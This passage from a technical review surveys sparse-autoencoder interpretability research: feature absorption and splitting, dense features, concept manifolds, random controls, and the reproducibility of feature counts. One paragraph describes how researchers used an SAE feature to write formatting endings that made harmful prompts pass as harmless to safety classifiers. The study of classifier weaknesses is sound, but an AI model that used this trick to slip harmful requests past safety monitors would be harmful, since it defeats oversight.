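Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failures of SAEs to the dictionaries they learn, but point out that superposition can make dense linear probes fail too. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, their formulas suggest that, ignoring constant factors, a sparse decoder needs about 920 dimensions, while reading every concept linearly takes about 20,000, far more than the 4,096 in a typical model. On Pythia-70M, their alternating method was the only unsupervised method they tested that beat a probe on the raw activations.

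A more powerful search for the code can improve an SAE's reconstructions without helping it learn the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. These SAEs had the best reconstructions of the five types but poor F1 scores. When the researchers represented the same features in fewer dimensions, the reconstructions improved while the F1 scores fell, because the SAEs were using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error.

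### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Peng and colleagues accept most of the negative results but argue that they concern the wrong task. In all of these studies, the researcher names a concept in advance and then tries to detect it, remove it or make a model express it. Besides the work on 113 datasets, they cite a study of 500 concepts by Wu and colleagues, in which four methods without an SAE, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than SAE features did. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are most useful when nobody knows the relevant concept yet.

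Suppose a researcher knows how many clicks each news headline in a dataset received and wants to find the concepts that predict clicks. A dense probe can predict the clicks, but the researcher cannot tell from its weights why some headlines get more than others. An SAE trained on headlines provides candidate concepts, such as protests, "how to" questions, economic inequality and cats. The researcher can check which of these features predict clicks and then test the resulting hypotheses on new headlines.

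The probing studies' best evidence for this argument is that SAE features helped expose faults in the data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmful and harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the formatting before the final comparison. Without the SAE, the dense probe might have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on new data, so the SAE may have contributed to the dense probe's near-perfect score.

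Bricken and colleagues found a feature for academic formatting instructions that their classifier associated with harmless prompts. They wrote three endings that activated it, such as a request for an abstract of at most 150 words, and added each one to 300 harmful prompts. Both the feature-based classifier and the dense one then rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. Endings based on the most important raw coordinates, which mostly thanked the model for its help, were far less effective. The SAE helped find a weakness in the dense classifier, even though that classifier did not use the SAE.

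Claims that SAEs aid discovery should also be tested against strong baselines, and raw coordinates are a weak one. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to discover that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI-written texts ended with a full stop more often. They then ran the dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have led them to the same fault. However, the dense probe gives one direction that mixes everything it has learned, so a less important fault could remain hidden, while an SAE probe lists its features separately. The SAE was also more convenient because public websites already describe its features.

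Those descriptions can be wrong or incomplete. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The living-room feature hardly works outside English, which its description omits. Someone who discovers a concept through such a feature still has to test the feature as a detector, using texts that distinguish the described concept from the narrower or broader one the feature may actually represent.

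## When the number of features misstates how a concept is stored

The number of SAE features a probe needs to detect a concept, $k$, depends on the dictionary as well as on the activation. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can give different values of $k$ for the same concept, even if both reconstruct the activations perfectly. So if a probe needs 20 features to detect a concept, it doesn't follow that the model stores the concept in 20 parts.

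### Splitting

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using the first letter of a word, a concept whose labels are beyond dispute. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with two worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They trained a dense probe for each letter on the activation at the new word, along with probes on 1 to 15 features from Google's public SAEs for this model.

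In one SAE with 16,000 features, two features lined up with the dense probe for the letter L, an example of the feature splitting described earlier. Feature 7112 fires on words that start with a lower-case "l", and feature 7657 on words that start with a capital "L". A probe for L that used two features had a clearly higher F1 score than one that used a single feature, while the score for N stayed roughly constant. Chanin and colleagues counted a split when adding a feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, and they found more splits in sparser SAEs.

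Suppose that 70% of the words starting with L are lower-case and that neither feature ever fires on other words. The lower-case feature alone then has an AUC of 0.85, and both together have an AUC of 1. An SAE with a single feature for L would reach 1 with $k = 1$. The activation and the dense probe are identical in both cases. (Description length penalises some splits of this kind, but not all.)

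### Absorption

Split features together cover the concept in a way a person can describe. In feature absorption, however, a general feature fails to fire on a seemingly arbitrary set of cases because more specific features cover those cases instead.

At layer 3, Chanin and colleagues found a main feature for words that start with S, feature 6510, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short". Feature 1085 fires on variants of "short". Its direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the dense probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's, but its value on "short" is about five times the main feature's typical value. It therefore adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the activation as the main feature typically does.

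An ablation showed that the model uses this contribution. Setting feature 1085 to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other feature did. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the feature's direction that lies along the probe before ablating the feature.

Training for sparsity favors this arrangement. Let $g$ and $s$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $g$ is the direction of a general property, such as "starts with S", and $s$ is the direction of a specific property that never occurs without the general one, such as "is the word *short*". Chanin and colleagues consider an SAE with two features and a degree of absorption $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The encoder reads the first feature along $g - \delta s$ and the second along $s$. The decoder writes $g$ for the first and $s + \delta g$ for the second.

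| Activation | First feature | Second feature | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ | $1$ | $0$ | $g$ |
| $g + s$ | $1 - \delta$ | $1$ | $(1-\delta)g + (s + \delta g) = g + s$ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the sum of the feature values, which the L1 penalty keeps small, falls as $\delta$ rises. If the general property occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the specific one in another 5%, the average sum is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. This calculation omits the usual constraint that every decoder direction has length one. With that constraint, the average sum with full absorption is 0.27, still below 0.30.

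With full absorption, the first feature fires on only 80% of the inputs that have the general property. A one-feature probe has an AUC of 0.90, and a perfect score requires two features, though one would be enough without absorption.

The count can grow much larger. Suppose 20 words, each making up 1% of the concept's cases, have absorbed the general feature. The one-feature AUC is again 0.90, but a perfect score now takes 21 features, and each one after the first adds only 0.005. A researcher could easily mistake these small gains for evidence that the model stores the concept in many weak parts. The 0.03 rule for splits would also fail to detect the absorption, since each extra feature raises F1 by less than 0.01.

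Partial absorption harms a probe less than full absorption does. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general property in a toy model, the general feature often fired alongside the specific one, with a value of about 0.2 instead of 1. AUC depends only on ranking, so a weak value contributes as much as a strong one, as long as the feature is exactly zero when the property is absent.

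Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in language models by looking for words that the dense probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main features. They counted a case only if a single other feature, at least slightly aligned with the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the answer. With this conservative test, they found absorption in every SAE they examined, at higher rates in wider and sparser ones. The test does not work beyond layer 17 of the model's 26 layers, because by then attention has copied the letter to a later token.

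The SAEBench test suite replaces the ablation with a check that works at any layer, measuring how much of the probe's direction each feature contributes. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption generally got worse as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, except in the Matryoshka SAE, whose nested dictionaries force a small set of features to reconstruct the activation without the rest. A concept's $k$ may therefore rise with width in one type of SAE and stay flat in another.

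### Counts that depend on width

A wider dictionary can also make $k$ smaller. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, because it then needs only one active feature for each object instead of two. If all combinations are equally common, the probes give these results:

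| Concept | Six features: $k$ for a perfect score | Nine features: $k$ for a perfect score | Best single feature's AUC (six / nine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 3 | 1.00 / 0.67 |
| Blue square | 2 | 1 | 0.88 / 1.00 |

The activation is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, but someone with only the larger SAE would conclude that the network has a unit for blue squares and stores blueness in three places.

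Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in real dictionaries by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first. The first had 49,152 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and the second had 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, so many features are not simply sums of broader ones.

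Small dictionaries also miss some concepts altogether. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features. The larger SAE had 657 features with no close counterpart in the smaller one, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%. A probe for "make sure" might therefore need one feature in the larger SAE but a combination of loosely related features in the smaller one.

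These effects oppose each other, so a simple trend between SAE width and accuracy is unlikely. Leask and colleagues ran one-feature probes on eight datasets, using GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, and described the relation between width and accuracy as "complex and dataset dependent". They recommend trying several widths for each task instead of looking for a correct one.

### Features that are almost always on

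Some SAE features fire on a tenth to a half of all tokens, which seems at odds with the aim of a sparse code. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these dense features are by-products of training. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE learned dense features again. The activations therefore contain signals present on most tokens, and the SAE represents them.

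Most of the very dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. SAE features cannot be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two features, one for each sign, which inflates $k$. Suppose the activation's value along a single direction averages 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The dense probe has an AUC of 0.92. A probe on the positive feature alone has an AUC of only 0.88, because it cannot rank the texts on which that feature is zero. Reaching 0.92 takes both features.

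Sun and colleagues could explain less than half of the dense features. Some track the position in a sentence or paragraph, others track the first letter of the next word, and one pair regulates how confident the model's predictions are. The meaning of another group changes from text to text. In one text, a pair of these features separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Amplifying one feature in the pair steered the model towards the topic that feature tracked in that text. A probe trained on labels with fixed meanings would detect little information in such a pair, even though the model uses it.

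Some dense features aren't real signals of this kind. Gao and colleagues saw many more dense features in GPT-2 small when they allowed 256 or especially 512 active features per token. With that many active features, an SAE can do well by learning something close to principal components. The features also became noticeably harder to interpret.

*Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (Deng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a small linear channel of rank 24 alongside the SAE, so that dense signals are not forced into a sparse code. The channel carries the dense part in up to 24 numbers per token, and the SAE reconstructs the rest. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this removed up to 84% of the dense features. It also improved sparse probing at the same sparsity for both BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. A count of active features leaves out the channel's 24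 numbers, but a comparison in bits should include them.

The model's predictions depend heavily on the removed part. Deleting it multiplied the next-token loss by 7.5, while deleting the top 24 principal components, which span nearly the same subspace, multiplied it by 2.8. Deng and colleagues also tested how accurately the topic of an exam question could be read from the activation. Deleting the 24-dimensional part lowered accuracy from 98.7% to chance, but deleting the 2,048 sparse features most closely aligned with topic barely changed it.

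This result shows that "number of features" can mean either how many are enough to detect a concept, which a probe measures, or how many must be removed before the concept becomes undetectable, which a deletion experiment measures. In the GPT-2 failure experiment, one feature for "the keys" was enough, but removing it would have left nine near-copies. Neither number measures how many dimensions the model uses, which for exam topics could be 24 or fewer.

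### Concepts along curves and surfaces

The concepts discussed so far have each had one direction, or a few. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, age, colour and date. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and moving an activation along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday changes the model's predictions smoothly. The researchers call such shapes manifolds, but say the name is "partly convention" and partly hope.

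An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. It can use a small, fixed group of features that spans the whole manifold, with values that change along it. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. Or it can tile the manifold with many features that each respond to one stretch of it.

If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle in a model's activations, the circle needs two dimensions, but an SAE with one feature for each day uses seven features. The direction halfway between Saturday and Sunday separates them from the other five days, so the concept "weekend" needs one direction in the activations but two features in the SAE's code. If a wider SAE had separate morning and evening features for each day, "weekend" would need four features.

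Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added features one at a time and measured how well the set reconstructed it. The reconstruction kept improving until the number of features was well above the manifold's dimension. The features mostly covered local stretches of the manifold, with a lot of overlap. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features for the final digit, which fire on one year in each decade, and others for the decade.

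In this situation, grouping features is more informative than counting them. Features that cover neighbouring stretches of a manifold may point in quite different directions, so clustering them by direction failed to recover known manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a statistical model of which features fire together and which exclude one another. It recovered the groups for temperature and colour without labels and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard this as a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups. The block-sparse featurizers described earlier are an attempt to build the groups into training instead.

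### Random controls

A small $k$ can be as misleading as a large one, because a large enough dictionary will contain a feature that matches almost any concept by luck. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random directions in the earlier control, the best single feature was only slightly less accurate than the best one in a trained SAE.

Other tests on Gemma-2-2B used the same idea. One control, the soft-frozen decoder, let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

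| Test | Trained SAE | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The soft-frozen version did at least as well as the trained SAE on a test of whether editing features changes one fact about a city without changing others. The variance explained fell to 0.58 when the decoder was fully random and fixed.

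Korznikov and colleagues conclude that standard tests cannot certify that an SAE has found meaningful features. The soft-frozen control is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because training can still change its directions a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point. The control's encoder is also trained. The frozen encoder is the stricter test, and the trained SAE did have an advantage over it.

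On the artificial data described earlier, the BatchTopK SAE reconstructs well but recovers almost none of the true directions. The number of features needed to represent a true property therefore reflects the SAE's arbitrary directions. This failure is not inevitable, since the TopK SAE succeeds on the same data, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its stricter limit on active features.

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights. SAEs on the trained model generally scored much higher, except on targeted probe perturbation, which deletes the features for one class and checks that probes for other classes still work. They advise against reading much into this exception, because the metric measures changes in a probe's accuracy, and probes on the random model were less accurate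 to begin with. The control shows that the SAEs' scores depend on what the model has learned, but not that individual features match the model's own units.

### Do the same features come back?

If a feature is a real unit of the model, a second SAE trained on the same activations should also contain it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. The SAEs each had 16,384 features and were trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. A feature counted as recurring in another SAE if the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and that of some feature there was at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs.

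The researchers call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. The shares depend on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

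Bloom's GPT-2 SAE belongs to the most stable type and has a similar number of active features, so another training run would probably reproduce most of its features. With more training, the share of unstable features in TopK SAEs fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable features have less effect on the model. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tend to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Deleting them barely affected reconstruction or next-token loss, even when Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many to offset their lower frequency. A probe for a common, meaningful concept is therefore more likely to rely on stable features.

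The unstable features may still represent something real. Together they occupy fewer effective dimensions than the stable features, and the space they span in one SAE approximates the space they span in another well. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE describes the same region with different axes. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true directions lay in a single plane. The 20 directions in the plane recurred about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred almost every time. Bhalla and colleagues offer a similar explanation for curved concepts, which is that many different sets of features can tile a curve equally well.

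The evidence for shared regions is less decisive in GPT-2 itself. The unstable features have an effective dimension equal to 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of any direction, so only agreement above that level supports a shared region.

The amount of training data has a larger effect than the seed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same reference feature with a cosine above 0.7. On Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

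| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK | Shared features, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

These figures may even overstate how consistently SAEs learn the same features. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights. Runs with independent starting weights might produce fewer matches.

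One-feature probing accuracy changed far less than the features did. For one ReLU SAE with 16,000 features, it was 0.791 with 5 million tokens and 0.808 with 500 million. For another, with more active features, it rose from 0.756 to 0.805. Two SAEs can therefore have nearly the same accuracy at $k = 1$ with different features.

The benchmark is not the main source of this variation. When Chanin re-ran SAEBench on one fixed, published SAE, the average scores were within 0.012 of the published ones on all but one metric.

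Recurrence is also a check on automatic descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but many features still received high interpretability scores. A plausible description therefore does not show that a feature will recur.

### What survives, and how to report $k$

Some conclusions do not require individual features to recur in other SAEs. Retention is measured from the full code, so it does not depend on how the SAE divides a concept among its features. A retention result must still hold in other dictionaries, but a researcher can test that without matching features. Results about a subspace or a group of features can also hold when the individual features change. Ablation results do not require recurrence either, since subtracting the direction of feature 17,491 from GPT-2's activations, for example,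 has the same effect on the model's answers whether or not another SAE contains that feature.

A low feature count reveals more than a high one. In a ReLU SAE, each feature projects the activation onto one direction and applies a threshold. If one feature detects a concept on well-chosen held-out texts, then one direction is enough to detect it, regardless of the results from other dictionaries. A high count shows only that this dictionary has no single feature for the concept. The reason could be splitting, absorption, opposite pairs, tiling or a dictionary that is too small, and a dense probe might still find one direction that works.

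The least secure claims are that a particular numbered feature is the model's own unit for a concept and that the model stores the concept in $k$ parts. Ghosh and colleagues advise researchers to check reproducibility explicitly before treating single features as scientific objects.

A practical remedy is to report $k$ for several dictionaries trained on the same layer. They should cover at least three widths, more than one level of sparsity and several random seeds, and include at least one frozen-encoder control. Every dictionary should be tested on the same texts with the same ranking rule, and features should be ranked only on the training texts. The target should be a fixed share of the dense probe's advantage over guessing, such as 95%. A target based on each SAE's own full code would be easier to reach for an SAE that had lost more of the concept.

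A paper might then report that a concept took a median of 3 features across twelve SAEs, with a range of 1 to 9, and that the frozen-encoder control failed to reach the target with 64. If the range were 1 to 60 and the count rose steadily with SAE width, splitting or tiling would be a likely explanation, and the next step would be to check which texts each added feature covers. The paper should also state how often the top feature has a close match in the other SAEs, since the count can stay the same while the features differ.

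For widely studied models, this takes little work beyond fitting more probes. Public SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small come in eight widths, and Google's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B come in several widths and sparsity levels. SAEs that differ only in their random seed are harder to find, so researchers may have to train those themselves.
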